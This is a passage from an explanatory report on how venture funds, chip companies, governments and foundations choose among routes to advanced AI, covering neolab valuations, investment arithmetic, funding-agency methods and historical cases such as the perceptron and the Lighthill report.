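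Investors can compare contracts for computing power more easily. The forecasting company FutureSearch reports in *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* that Reflection AI, which builds freely downloadable models, rents chips for $150 million a month under a lease that either side can end with 90 days' notice. The $4.6 billion Reflection has raised would cover less than 31 months of rent, with nothing left for salaries, so an investor would want to know who will pay after that.

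Investors must also persuade the founder to take their money. Heather Gorham of the small venture firm Flying Fish contacted Silver in early 2024, almost two years before he left DeepMind, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026). Her firm was Ineffable's first investor. She helped Ineffable secure its computing deal with Google Cloud and has since joined the company.

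### The arithmetic of a long shot

Suppose an investor pays $40 million for 1% of a laboratory, which values the whole company at $4 billion. The laboratory later sells new shares to raise more money, and the investor's stake shrinks to 0.5%. This is called dilution. If the company succeeds and is worth $400 billion, the stake is worth $2 billion, or fifty times the original investment. In general,

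return multiple = fraction of the stake left after dilution × value at success ÷ value at entry

In this example, a success returns 0.5 × 400 ÷ 4 = 50 times the investment. If failure returns nothing, the investor breaks even on average when the chance of success is 1/50, or 2%. A fund that wants to triple its money on average needs a chance of 3/50, or 6%. Tripling money over ten years is a return of 11.6% a year.

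These numbers depend heavily on how much a successful laboratory is assumed to be worth. OpenAI's November 2026 funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion, and at that value the break-even chance of success falls to 0.64%. Nobody can reliably tell a 2% chance from a 6% one for a method that has never been tried at scale, yet that difference decides whether the fund meets its target. A large investment is therefore weak evidence that a route will work, because its backers may expect it to fail nineteen times out of twenty.

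A fund can survive such odds only by making many bets. A fund with twenty independent investments, each with a 6% chance of a fiftyfold return, would triple its money on average but still have a 29% chance of all twenty failing. Radical Ventures describes the same reasoning, saying that most neolabs will never reach the frontier but one that does may pay for the whole portfolio.

#### What an acquisition changes

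A larger company may buy the laboratory before anyone knows whether its thesis is right. Let q be the chance of a sale and r the multiple it returns. The required chance of the big success becomes

p = (target multiple − q × r) ÷ 50

If there is a 40% chance that a buyer pays $4 billion before any dilution, the investor gets its money back in those cases, so r = 1. The chance of a big success needed to break even then falls from 2% to 1.2%, while the chance needed to triple the money falls only from 6% to 5.2%. The possibility of a modest sale therefore helps a fund avoid losses but does little to make it successful.

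A sale at a high price has a larger effect. If a buyer pays $40 billion for the laboratory, the investor gets a fivefold return after the usual dilution. A one-in-five chance of such a sale therefore repays the investment on average, even if the laboratory has no chance of reaching $400 billion. To triple the money on average, the investor would then need a 4% chance of the $400 billion outcome. The sale may not advance the laboratory's technical path, since the new owner can assign the team to the owner's existing language models.

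Radical expects fewer good sales of laboratories in future, because most large cloud companies already have a partner laboratory and regulators are watching such deals more closely. In some deals, the buyer hires the researchers and licenses their work without buying the company, which can leave investors with little. If a laboratory's approach fails, its founders can still find well-paid jobs, but its investors may recover nothing.

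### Paying in stages

Investors can limit their losses by funding a cheap first test before committing the rest of the money. Suppose a laboratory needs $1 billion and has a 2% chance of success. The first stage costs $100 million and produces encouraging results 10% of the time. After encouraging results, the chance of success is 20%; otherwise it is zero. An investor who commits everything at the start spends $1 billion. One who continues only after encouraging results spends an average of $100 million + 0.1 × $900 million = $190 million for the same 2% chance.

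Investing in stages saves investors money only if they learn something between rounds. Core Automation raised its first $100 million at a $1 billion valuation, and by May 2026 it was discussing a round of $300–500 million at about $4 billion, according to Sacra, a company that researches private businesses. In August, Axios (2026) found a regulatory filing for up to $500 million. Flapping Airplanes' valuation rose from $1.5 billion to $6 billion within the year. Staging worked as intended if private results justified these increases, but if investors were mostly reacting to one another, later investors paid higher prices without any better information.

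Investors who pay a higher price also need better odds of success. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence (SSI) was valued at $5 billion in its first funding round in September 2024, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026)). By 2025 it was valued at $32 billion. Assuming the same dilution and a value of $400 billion if SSI succeeds, an investor who buys at $32 billion needs a 16% chance of success to break even and a 48% chance to triple the money.

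Ineffable and LeCun's AMI Labs skipped the small first stage of funding. LeCun was seeking about $586 million in December 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and AMI raised $1.03 billion three months later. A billion-dollar first round makes sense if investors can learn little from small experiments about how a method behaves at scale, but they give up the chance to stop after investing only a small amount.

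### Why chip and cloud companies invest

Nvidia announced what it called a substantial investment in SSI in July 2026, without giving a sum (Nvidia, 2026). Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026) puts it at $5 billion. The money, together with access to Nvidia's next generation of chips, should increase SSI's computing power tenfold within twelve months, according to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026).

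Part of the money returns to Nvidia as sales. Suppose SSI spends 60% of the $5 billion on Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia keeps 70 cents of every dollar after the cost of making them. Nvidia then recovers $2.1 billion, leaving $2.9 billion at risk. An ordinary investor would need a 2% chance of success to break even, but Nvidia would need about 1.2%. This advantage disappears if another customer would have bought the same chips anyway, which is likely when chips are scarce.

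Nvidia also wants to keep prominent laboratories from using other companies' chips. SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips, according to 卜's article *前OpenAI首席科学家获英伟达"重仓"，安全超级智能迎来算力飞跃* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Nvidia announced a similar arrangement with Thinking Machines, which combined an investment with at least one gigawatt of Nvidia systems. Nvidia also got to see SSI's research before deciding whether to invest, which few investors do.

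Google invests in Ineffable and provides its cloud computing. Amazon joined the investment arms of rival chipmakers Nvidia and AMD in a €267 million round for the world-model company Odyssey, according to The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026). Companies like these can profit from several competing routes if each needs a lot of computing power. They have less reason to pay for whole brain emulation, where chips are not the main constraint.

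### Five bets compared

The break-even chances below assume that the stake halves through dilution and that success is worth $400 billion.

| Laboratory | Thesis | Money raised | Valuation (break-even chance) | Public results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Undisclosed new research direction | About $8 billion | $32 billion in 2025 (16%) | None |
| AMI Labs | World models that predict abstract states | $1.03 billion | $4.5 billion including the new money (2.3%) | Related papers with small models |
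| Ineffable Intelligence | Reinforcement learning without human data | $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion (2.6%) | None |
| Core Automation | New learning algorithms and automated research | $100 million confirmed | $1 billion (0.5%) | No product by May 2026 |
| Flapping Airplanes | Learning from far less data | About $1.2 billion | $6 billion (3%) | No product at its January funding |

How much SSI has raised in total is uncertain. FutureSearch puts it at about $8 billion, counting Nvidia's $5 billion and about $3 billion from earlier rounds. However, the Phoenix article cites $7 billion before Nvidia invested, which would make the total $12 billion.

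#### Sutskever's age of research

Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an "age of research" and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies could improve models by enlarging them. He argues that models are now so large that the field must go back to looking for new ideas, "just with big computers", as quoted in Transformer. He has told investors little about his own ideas except that he thinks they are promising and wants to investigate them.

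Sutskever's co-operation with Nvidia follows from this argument. In the announcement he said SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up", so he treats research as the step that finds something to scale. The evidence since November 2025, when he proposed a new age of research, is mixed. Language models have kept improving quickly, which counts against any claim that the old method had stopped working. But much of the recent improvement came from new kinds of post-training, which he could reasonably count as research.

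#### Sequoia's case for research

Cahn makes a similar distinction, between supporters of scaling and supporters of research, to explain Sequoia's investment in Flapping Airplanes. Supporters of scaling want to put as much money as the economy can spare into today's language models, and they favour work that produces results in one or two years. Supporters of research think general intelligence is two or three breakthroughs away. They would fund many projects lasting five to ten years, each unlikely to work, to try a wider range of ideas. Cahn concedes that the two approaches overlap, since research needs chips and better methods make chips more productive.

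He thinks data is now the bottleneck because developers have already used the internet's text. The Decoder reports that Flapping Airplanes estimates people learn from 100,000 to 1,000,000 times less data than current models. The laboratory may replace gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights. A gap that large suggests that a more data-efficient method exists, but an investor can't infer from it that this team will find one.

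Cahn also worries that scaling draws students away from fundamental research and could delay general intelligence. Neolabs also draw people away from academic research. Spector left his doctoral programme to run Flapping Airplanes, and the Stanford professor Stefano Ermon told Clark that academic turnover was the highest he had seen in a decade. Ermon had just raised $50 million for the diffusion company Inception.

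#### AMI, Ineffable and Core Automation

AMI has the most public evidence behind its thesis. Researchers close to LeCun released papers in May 2026 that support his choice of what a model should predict but also show that current models are brittle, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). AMI plans to publish research and open-source some of its technology (SiliconANGLE, 2026), so outsiders should be able to follow its progress.

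Ineffable has published nothing. FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* forecasts a first public result in November 2027, with an 80% range from April 2027 to September 2029, and gives games or simulated environments as the most likely subject. Another success in a game would resemble Silver's past achievements, so investors would learn more from a system that taught itself something useful in a field without a ready-made simulator.

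Core Automation uses AI agents to run much of its own research and wants designs that improve faster with scale than transformers do, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. Its difficulty is that the larger laboratories could adopt a similar idea and sell it through their existing products before Core Automation runs out of money, according to Sacra's *Core Automation's narrow timing risk*.

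### A bet against early superintelligence

FutureSearch has forecast when each of six neolabs will first have a frontier model, which it defines as one of the top five on a recognised index. If a laboratory doesn't release its models, reporting and independent experts would have to establish that a model is of that class. FutureSearch's forecast ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

| Laboratory | Median date | Range |
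|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | April 2031 | November 2027 – July 2039 |
| Reflection AI | October 2031 | June 2028 – never |
| Thinking Machines | January 2032 | July 2028 – June 2041 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | October 2036 | August 2029 – never |
| Discovery Loop | January 2038 | June 2029 – never |
| AMI Labs | June 2039 | September 2030 – never |

The wide ranges matter more than the medians. FutureSearch's separate article on Ineffable gives March 2034 as the median, two and a half years earlier than the median in the table. But all the forecasts give neolabs far less computing power than the leaders. Even Thinking Machines, the best supplied of the six, has a median forecast of 0.9 gigawatts at the end of 2028, while OpenAI is building towards ten.

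FutureSearch expects superhuman AI around 2031 and thinks OpenAI or Anthropic will build it before any neolab has anything serious, which would make most neolabs too late to matter. It concludes that neolab investors must expect language models to stop improving and doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development. In its view, these investors are betting on a narrow range of futures in which AI becomes enormously valuable, but only after ten years or more and perhaps by a different method.

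This argument explains well when the investments would pay off, but it is a poor guide to what investors believe. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 70% chance that an existing leader reaches superintelligence first and makes the neolab worthless. To triple the money, the neolab needs a 6% chance of success overall, which means a 20% chance in the remaining cases. That is a high bar, but an investor could think the neolab meets it and still consider early superintelligence likely. SSI also fits the argument poorly, because FutureSearch gives it about a 10% chance of having a frontier model by November 2027.

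A new kind of system, such as an excellent robot controller from AMI, might succeed without appearing on a language-model index, and FutureSearch accepts that its measure may miss such a success. The date of success still matters to a fund. If AMI took thirteen years to pay off, a fund would need 4.2 times its money rather than three to earn the same annual return, and the required chance of success in the $4 billion example would rise from 6% to 8.3%.

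Investors may also get paid long before 2031 if a larger company buys the laboratory for its researchers or for one useful method. FutureSearch's forecasts don't directly cover such a sale, which is probably the strongest reason to invest in an approach that may not reach superintelligence first. The sale depends on finding a buyer while the leading laboratories still worry that they are missing something.

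Some investors are probably hedging. GV's *Better Wings* notes that firms that backed the established laboratories also backed Flapping Airplanes, and takes this as a sign that AI has room for new entrants. It could equally mean that the firms want protection in case scaling stalls. A fund with a large stake in a language-model company would then lose heavily, but a small stake in an alternative might become valuable. Such a fund could therefore have a reason to invest in an alternative even if it expects superintelligence soon.

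### Diversity or several copies of one idea

Venture investors have funded methods that the large laboratories treat as secondary. Without outside investors, David Silver and Yann LeCun would have had to compete for chips with teams improving a large laboratory's main product.

But investors also fund several versions of the same idea. AMI, World Labs, Odyssey and Emulate all work on world models. Fortune (2026) notes that Core Automation and Adaption Labs both pursue continual learning. Core Automation and Flapping Airplanes both want models that need less data. These companies aren't pure duplicates, since their designs may differ, but as in the ten-team example, each further team on a route probably adds less than the one before.

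A single fund has good reason to avoid backing several companies with the same thesis. If its twenty bets all succeeded or failed together, its chance of losing everything would be 94%, compared with 29% if they were independent. Nobody applies that reasoning across funds. Each fund can reasonably want one world-model company in its portfolio, and together they can finance a dozen. The largest investors also overlap. Sequoia has backed SSI, Ineffable and Flapping Airplanes, and Nvidia has invested in at least four of the five companies compared above.

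Radical counts more than 40 neolab founders from DeepMind, more than from the other three frontier laboratories in its comparison combined. Founders who trained in the same place may share assumptions about which alternatives are worth trying, even when they disagree with their former employer.

The variety of technical paths this money has funded is impossible to measure, because SSI, which raised about 70% of the five companies' $11.4 billion, keeps its method secret. According to the Wallstreetcn article, SSI is researching neglected aspects of how the human brain works. That description could fit a new path or an adjustment to the familiar one.

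Companies pursuing less fashionable routes raise much less money. Unreasonable Labs, Yuan Cao's neurosymbolic company, raised $13.5 million in March 2026, and AMI raised 76 times as much that month. Whole brain emulation is an even worse fit for a fund that must return its investors' money in about ten years.

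## How governments and foundations have chosen among approaches

Governments and foundations can fund approaches that don't suit venture funds, and their record is mixed. Canada supported neural networks for a few hundred thousand dollars a year when the method was out of fashion. Japan, the United States and the European Union each spent hundreds of millions on plans for AI or brain simulation that missed their main goals. The difference was due partly to luck and partly to how the funders chose.

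### Peer review by panel

In peer review, researchers judge other researchers' proposals. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which relies heavily on this method, received £8.8 billion of the roughly £13.9 billion that Britain's science department, DSIT, allocated to research and development in 2025–26.

In early 2026 UKRI held a competition, described in its *Fundamental AI Research Lab*, for research organisations to propose a laboratory for AI research that companies weren't pursuing because it was too early or too risky. UKRI didn't specify a technical route. Applicants registered by 16 March, submitted a written bid, and sent a small team to an interview with an expert panel in April. The panel assessed each bid on eight weighted criteria, with most weight on the vision and the team's ability. It then made its recommendation to the research council holding the money, which also considered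 the "strategic context". The winner would get 18 months of research funding and face a second review before receiving the rest.

UKRI had planned one award of up to £40 million, but in June it announced two laboratories that will share up to £60 million. SOFAIR, led by University College London, will explore new architectures that run on widely available hardware. BOLD, led by Oxford, will work on new learning algorithms, robots and AI that works alongside people. Each gets about £8 million at first.

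Panels catch technical mistakes and limit favouritism, but they can judge unusual ideas too harshly. Reviewers have often built their careers on established methods, and averaging their scores favours proposals that nobody dislikes. Suppose three reviewers give a bold proposal 10, 9 and 2 out of 10, and a safe one 7, 7 and 8. The safe one wins with an average of 7.3 to 7, although two of the three reviewers preferred the bold one.

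### The empowered programme manager

The American defence research agency DARPA gives much more power to individuals. It hires programme managers for a few years, and each one designs a programme, chooses the teams and can stop paying those that fall behind. To decide whether a programme is worth starting, the agency uses eight questions written by George Heilmeier, its director from 1975 to 1977. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* lists them, in substance, as follows:

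1. What are you trying to do, in words free of jargon?
2. How do people tackle the problem now, and where do their methods fall short?
3. What does your approach add, and why should it work?
4. Who would benefit from success, and how much would it matter to them?
5. What could go wrong?
6. How much will it cost?
7. When will the work be finished?
8. Which "exams", halfway through and at the end, will show whether it has succeeded?

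The last question is the hardest for anyone proposing a route to superintelligence. A team building world models can promise that a robot will stack unfamiliar objects by a certain date, but nobody knows whether passing that exam would bring general intelligence closer. The catechism's questions are better for identifying vague plans than wrong ones. Steven Buchsbaum, a former DARPA manager, calls them a "useful conversation starter" in The Learning Agency's *Does the Heilmeier Catechism Need a 2.0?*.

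*The DARPA Model* describes a "portfolio policy" in which a manager pays several teams to try different ideas and brings the teams together to compare results.

#### Britain's ARIA

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set up in 2023, adapts this model. It first chooses broad areas called opportunity spaces. According to ARIA's *How we work*, an area must matter greatly to society, be under-explored relative to its potential, and be ready for new people or money to make a difference. A Programme Director then designs a programme within the area. Nora Ammann, who runs one such programme, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that a programme must change what people think is possible or valuable, have the potential for very large social and economic returns, and be unlikely to happen without ARIA.

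ARIA (2024) sets out how a director then picks projects:

1. Applicants send a concept paper of at most three pages. The director and at least one outside expert review it, and ARIA encourages or discourages a full proposal.
2. The director and at least three other experts, two of them from outside ARIA, score each full proposal against published criteria.
3. They meet to discuss the proposals. The director then drafts a portfolio and defends it at a selection meeting.
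4. The chief executive approves the final choice.

No single reviewer can pass or fail a bid, and the overall score isn't an average. ARIA expects proposals to "spike", meaning they may be excellent on some criteria and weak on others. The bold proposal with scores of 10, 9 and 2 could therefore win if the director found the third reviewer's objection unconvincing.

This method depends on the director's judgement, so ARIA limits each director's term, usually to three years with a possible two-year extension, according to its *Term-limited by design* (2026). The first two cohorts spent their early months defining their own opportunity spaces, but ARIA's *Opportunity spaces* now lists seven that the agency has set in advance. New directors can start sooner, but they have less room to pursue ideas outside those seven.

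The main advantage of leaving the choice to a programme director instead of a panel is speed. David Dalrymple, then director of the Safeguarded AI programme, was about to select a team, through a competition, to develop specialised AI for mathematically checked safety guarantees. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he recalls telling colleagues that he would probably choose nobody, because general models from the frontier laboratories would soon have many of the same abilities. The chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop the competition at once, and the chief executive agreed. Dalrymple moved the programme's focus to tools for mathematical checking. A panel would have found it hard to cancel a competition so close to its deadline. But applicants lost the work they had put in, and the programme now depends more on progress in general models.

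### How foundations rank causes

Some foundations choose a problem before they consider any proposal. Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, compares causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness. It sets a budget for each cause it selects and hires specialists to find grantees by approaching people directly or through open calls. A specialist investigates a promising applicant and writes a case for the grant, which a senior colleague has to approve.

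When a foundation chooses a cause before considering technical routes, that choice affects which technical work it funds. A foundation that has chosen "risks from advanced AI" will look for ways to reduce the danger from whichever route is ahead. It has no particular reason to ask whether world models deserve more money than language models. The neglectedness test can favour an unpopular route, but only if staff treat each route as a separate cause.

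In 2017 Open Philanthropy made an exception by giving $30 million over three years directly to OpenAI. It said at the time that the benefit would come mainly from a partnership, including a board seat, through which it could influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. OpenAI went on to lead the scaling of language models. Nobody can observe how OpenAI would have behaved without that board member, so the result is weak evidence of whether the grant was wise.

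### Two early retreats from AI

These methods are more fairly judged by what funders could have known at the time than by outcomes, which depend partly on luck. The decline of support for perceptrons in the 1960s is a good first case because perceptrons were an early form of the neural networks that dominate AI today.

The US Office of Naval Research funded the perceptron, a simple neural network invented by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, and announced it to the press in 1958. Newspapers predicted a machine that would walk, talk and be conscious. Supporters of rule-based, symbolic AI, who competed with Rosenblatt for money, thought these claims absurd. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, quotes Marvin Minsky, the leading critic, recalling that neural network researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines". Seymour Papert, Minsky's co-author,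 later acknowledged that they wrote their 1969 book *Perceptrons* partly because they thought the method was wasting research funds.

The mathematics in the book was sound. A single unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. Suppose it should output 1 only when exactly one input is 1. Both w₁ and w₂ must then exceed t. When both inputs are 0 the sum is 0, so t can't be negative. Whatever the weights, w₁ + w₂ is then greater than t, so the unit wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. Adding another layer of units solves the problem, but in 1969 researchers had no good way to train the extra layer.

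Minsky and Papert judged that networks with more layers would probably disappoint too. Olazaran considers this the weakest part of their argument, because it rested on intuition. The mathematician H. D. Block, who had worked with Rosenblatt, objected in a 1970 review that the potential of such networks was "still mostly unexplored". Many readers nevertheless took the book as a verdict on the whole approach.

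The book can't have caused the decline by itself. Olazaran dates the crisis to the mid-1960s, and a neural network group at the Stanford Research Institute had already moved to symbolic robotics. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson, quoted in Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains*, thought the main reason was that nobody could train networks with several layers. Olazaran puts more weight on rivalry and institutions, but he comes from a school of sociology that looks for such causes. He also interviewed participants in 1989, when neural networks were popular again and people had reasons to revise their stories.

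The critics also received more funding. ARPA (now DARPA) gave MIT about $2.2 million in 1963 for a computing project that included Minsky's group, and later provided about $3 million a year. Rosenblatt's backers spent far less. KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*, a secondary account, cites the naval research official Marvin Denicoff on the size of the gap but gives no total.

Funders reasonably refused to pay for bigger perceptrons in 1969, but they had less reason to give up on layered networks. The proof of the perceptron's limits didn't cover layered networks, and a few theorists could have kept studying them for little money. The mathematics for training them was within reach, and Paul Werbos described much of it in a 1974 doctoral thesis. Earlier support might have brought the training method forward by a decade, but it could hardly have produced a modern language model, because no funder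 could have fixed the lack of fast computers.

#### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research and wanted an overall view, so it asked one eminent outsider, the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill, to survey the field. In his 1973 report, Lighthill approved of practical automation and of computer models of the nervous system, but he was scathing about the work meant to connect them, especially research on general-purpose robots.

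Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. A chess player has about 35 possible moves in a typical position, so looking ahead ten moves by brute force means considering nearly 3 million billion (35¹⁰) sequences. He argued that methods that worked on toy problems would therefore fail on real ones. The council sharply reduced its support, and AI research survived at only a few British universities. The field recovered in 1983 with the Alvey programme, a five-year effort worth about £350 million, of which the government paid roughly £200 million.

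Lighthill was right about the combinatorial explosion and that researchers had promised too much. But the council published his report with replies from specialists, some of whom argued strongly for continuing, so it knew that experts disagreed. Relying so heavily on one survey was a bad decision, even if many of the projects deserved to lose their grants. Geoffrey Hinton was then a doctoral student at Edinburgh, working on neural networks against the prevailing advice. He later struggled to find funding in Britain and moved to California, where he helped revive the method.

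### Three very large plans

In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project, a much larger commitment than Britain's Science Research Council had made. The ministry wanted Japan to lead in computing instead of following IBM, and it chose to build parallel computers designed for logical reasoning. Over the next ten years it spent more than $400 million. The researchers built working machines and a new programming language, but few companies wanted them, and in 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

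Backing logic-based AI was defensible in 1982, when rule-based expert systems were the most promising commercial form of AI. Tying the approach to special hardware was riskier, because ordinary chips were already improving quickly and any custom machine had to stay ahead of them for a decade. The project also funded no serious competing approach, such as learning systems on standard computers.

The Japanese plan alarmed US officials. In 1983 DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years on chips, parallel computers and AI. Officials justified it by its military uses as well as the race with Japan. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned, has chapters on an assistant for fighter pilots, a driverless land vehicle and the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of simple processors. The initiative never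 achieved machine intelligence, and the driverless vehicle was far from usable when DARPA ended the project.

DARPA lost less than Japan because it had paid for several kinds of work and could move money between them. Jacob Schwartz, who took charge of its computing office in 1987, cut expert systems heavily. Soon afterwards, The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* reported that the agency would offer two-year seed grants for neural networks to test whether a long-term investment was wise. A study by MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had recommended more funding. In 1989 a small neural network learned to steer a van at Carnegie Mellon University, in a driving project that Strategic Computing had helped to fund. Still, a change in one agency's priorities could disrupt the whole field. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) notes that most federal money for AI had come from DARPA and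 other defence units.

#### The Human Brain Project

The European Commission selected the Human Brain Project in January 2013, after an expert review of six finalists for a new class of billion-euro "flagship" projects. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, had said in 2009 that scientists could build a simulated human brain within ten years. Supporters also promised new treatments for brain disease and more efficient computers.

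In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists threatened to boycott the Human Brain Project over its narrow aims and its management. A mediator largely agreed with them, and in early 2015 the project's board of directors voted to disband the three-member executive committee that included its founder, Henry Markram. The project ended in 2023, having cost about €600 million, including about €400 million from the EU. It did not simulate a human brain, but it produced detailed brain atlases and a shared computing platform that many researchers use.

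The simulation failed more because of a bad decision than bad luck. Biologists had published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, with its 302 neurons, in 1986, but in 2013 nobody could yet simulate that worm faithfully. A human brain has almost 300 million times as many neurons. An honest answer to Heilmeier's eighth question would have made simulating the worm or a fly the mid-term exam. Panel review didn't prevent the mistake, partly because the competition called for a single grand vision.

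### The small grants that kept neural networks alive

Much smaller sums helped neural networks survive their unpopular years. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published the paper that made backpropagation famous. The method calculates how much each weight in a layered network contributed to an error, so that training can adjust every weight. They thanked two funders, a private charity called the System Development Foundation and the Office of Naval Research, which had paid for Rosenblatt's perceptrons almost thirty years earlier.

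The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) helped bring Hinton to Toronto in 1987. By 2004 neural networks were out of fashion again, and many AI conferences preferred other statistical methods. CIFAR nevertheless agreed to fund a programme led by Hinton on how brains and machines learn to perceive. The programme cost a few hundred thousand dollars a year and paid mainly for regular meetings and collaboration among a small group that included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio.

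In 2012 Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a deep neural network. A few months later Google bought their three-person company for a reported $44 million, several times what the programme had cost in its first eight years. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

CIFAR couldn't have predicted this, but it made a good decision given what it knew in 2004. The researchers had strong records, the open question was important, and another year of funding cost very little. Even a 1% chance of a result worth $1 billion would have justified spending $5 million over a decade. But judging the method by this programme alone makes it look too successful, because many small grants preserve ideas that never work. Nobody has compared the total cost of those grants with the gains from the few that succeed.

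CIFAR could also achieve a lot with little money because others paid for nearly everything else. Universities paid the professors, the video game industry had developed the graphics chips, and another research group had labelled the millions of images. The winning network trained on two consumer graphics cards in under a week. A small continuing grant is best at keeping a research approach available when the decisive experiment is cheap, but large AI experiments now cost millions of dollars.

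### What public and charitable money backs now

ARIA's AI work shows that public money doesn't automatically go to alternatives. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) describes the largest recent expansion of this work, a £50 million Scaling Inference Lab where start-ups can test hardware intended to make large AI systems cheaper to run, which mostly helps the main route. Safeguarded AI, a programme of about £60 million according to its director's MATS profile, develops mathematical checks on the output of AI agents. A third effort, AI Scientist, is closer to a trial of competing methods. ARIA paid for 12 nine-month projects in which AI plans and runs real experiments, with designs ranging from neurosymbolic models to systems that control robots through vision and language.

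ARIA is also allowed to underspend. In 2025–26 it used £152.3 million of its £183.9 million limit, across all fields of science, and it describes the flexibility to scale or stop programmes as part of getting value for money. A funder that must spend its whole budget by the end of the year has a reason to keep weak projects going.

#### The British stake in Ineffable Intelligence

The British government has also started to invest like a venture fund. It set up the Sovereign AI Unit in November 2025 with up to £500 million, according to DSIT. In April 2026 the unit bought a stake in Ineffable Intelligence, David Silver's company, which works on reinforcement learning from experience. The government's announcement, *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, cites Silver's record, the prospect of scientific breakthroughs, and the wish to make Britain "an AI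 maker". It doesn't compare his approach with any other.

The government hasn't disclosed how much the Sovereign AI Unit invested, but says its typical investment is £1–10 million. The state-owned British Business Bank invested another $20 million, which is 1.8% of the $1.1 billion round and about 0.4% of the company at the $5.1 billion valuation reported by Reuters. Even if the Sovereign AI Unit invested £10 million, the two investments would total only about 3% of the round.

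Ineffable would almost certainly have raised its money anyway, so the investment probably wouldn't meet ARIA's condition that the work be unlikely without public help. The unit may have more influence through its other support. Sovereign AI (2026) mentions visas and time on Britain's largest AI supercomputers, and six other start-ups, including the world-model company Odyssey, are getting supercomputer access. These benefits could affect where a laboratory locates, even if it would exist without them.

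#### American programmes and foundations

American agencies have spread their money over several routes. DARPA began a programme in 2022 to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. In 2023 the National Institutes of Health committed $150 million over five years to technologies for mapping brain wiring, which whole brain emulation would need. In July 2025 the National Science Foundation announced $100 million for AI institutes, most of them focused on uses such as materials, drug discovery and education.

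Foundations concentrate on safety and academic research. In early 2025, Coefficient Giving launched an open call with about $40 million for technical AI safety. In 2022, the philanthropists Eric and Wendy Schmidt pledged $125 million over five years to AI2050, which funds individual researchers working on hard problems in AI, including its safety and social effects. Neither programme aimed to find a better route to superintelligence.

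#### How much these sums can buy

OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, or about $5.7 million an hour. Some of the public and charitable sums compare with that rate as follows, with pounds converted at $1.33.

| Funding | Amount and period | Equivalent time at OpenAI's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI Unit | Up to £500 million, several years | 5 days |
| ARIA, all fields | £152 million, 2025–26 | 36 hours |
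| US AI institutes | $100 million, 2025 awards | 18 hours |
| SOFAIR and BOLD laboratories | Up to £60 million, about six years | 14 hours |
| Coefficient Giving's safety call | About $40 million, 2025 | 7 hours |
| British Business Bank's stake in Ineffable | $20 million, one payment | 3.5 hours |

Public funders can't compete at this scale, but they can make a difference where chips aren't the main constraint. The $150 million for mapping brain wiring is large for a field with fewer than 500 people working directly on emulation. It could help lower the price of a mouse brain map from $7 billion to an amount someone else would pay.

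For routes that do need chips, a modest public allocation can still support a useful first test. UKRI's original call guaranteed its planned laboratory 2 million chip-hours a year, equal to about 230 chips running continuously. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million chips at the end of 2025. At the utilisation assumed earlier for Chinese training runs, 2 million hours on similar chips would allow between five and six runs the size of GPT-3, the 2020 model that convinced many people scaling worked. A laboratory whose new learning algorithm did well at that size would have much better evidence to show a private investor than most neolabs have today.

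## Why most effort gathers on one approach

A public laboratory that invents a new learning algorithm will probably have to test it on chips designed for older ones. This is one reason funders with very different motives end up backing the same approach, language models. Other reasons are how researchers measure progress and build careers, and how companies copy rivals and earn revenue. Some of these pressures reflect good evidence that language models work, but some would favour them even if a better method existed.

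### Chips that suit some methods better

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks. By 1989 researchers had both backpropagation and the layered designs that later succeeded at recognising images, but most of the field ignored them for another two decades. Training a network is mostly matrix multiplication, which consists of many simple calculations that a chip can do in parallel. Ordinary processors of the time carried out instructions one after another and could fetch only a little data from memory at once. Graphics chips made for video games happened to be much better at parallel calculation.

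Software also favoured the rival tradition. Until the mid-1990s, AI students usually learned LISP or Prolog, programming languages well suited to logical rules. Neural networks were cumbersome to write in either, so most people who wanted one worked in lower-level code.

A method can lose out because it suits existing chips poorly, even if it needs less computation. Suppose a new design reaches a given score with a third of the arithmetic a transformer needs, but today's chips run it at 5% of their peak speed and run the transformer at 40%. The new design then takes 2.7 times as long to train as the transformer. On a chip that suited both equally, it would take a third as long.

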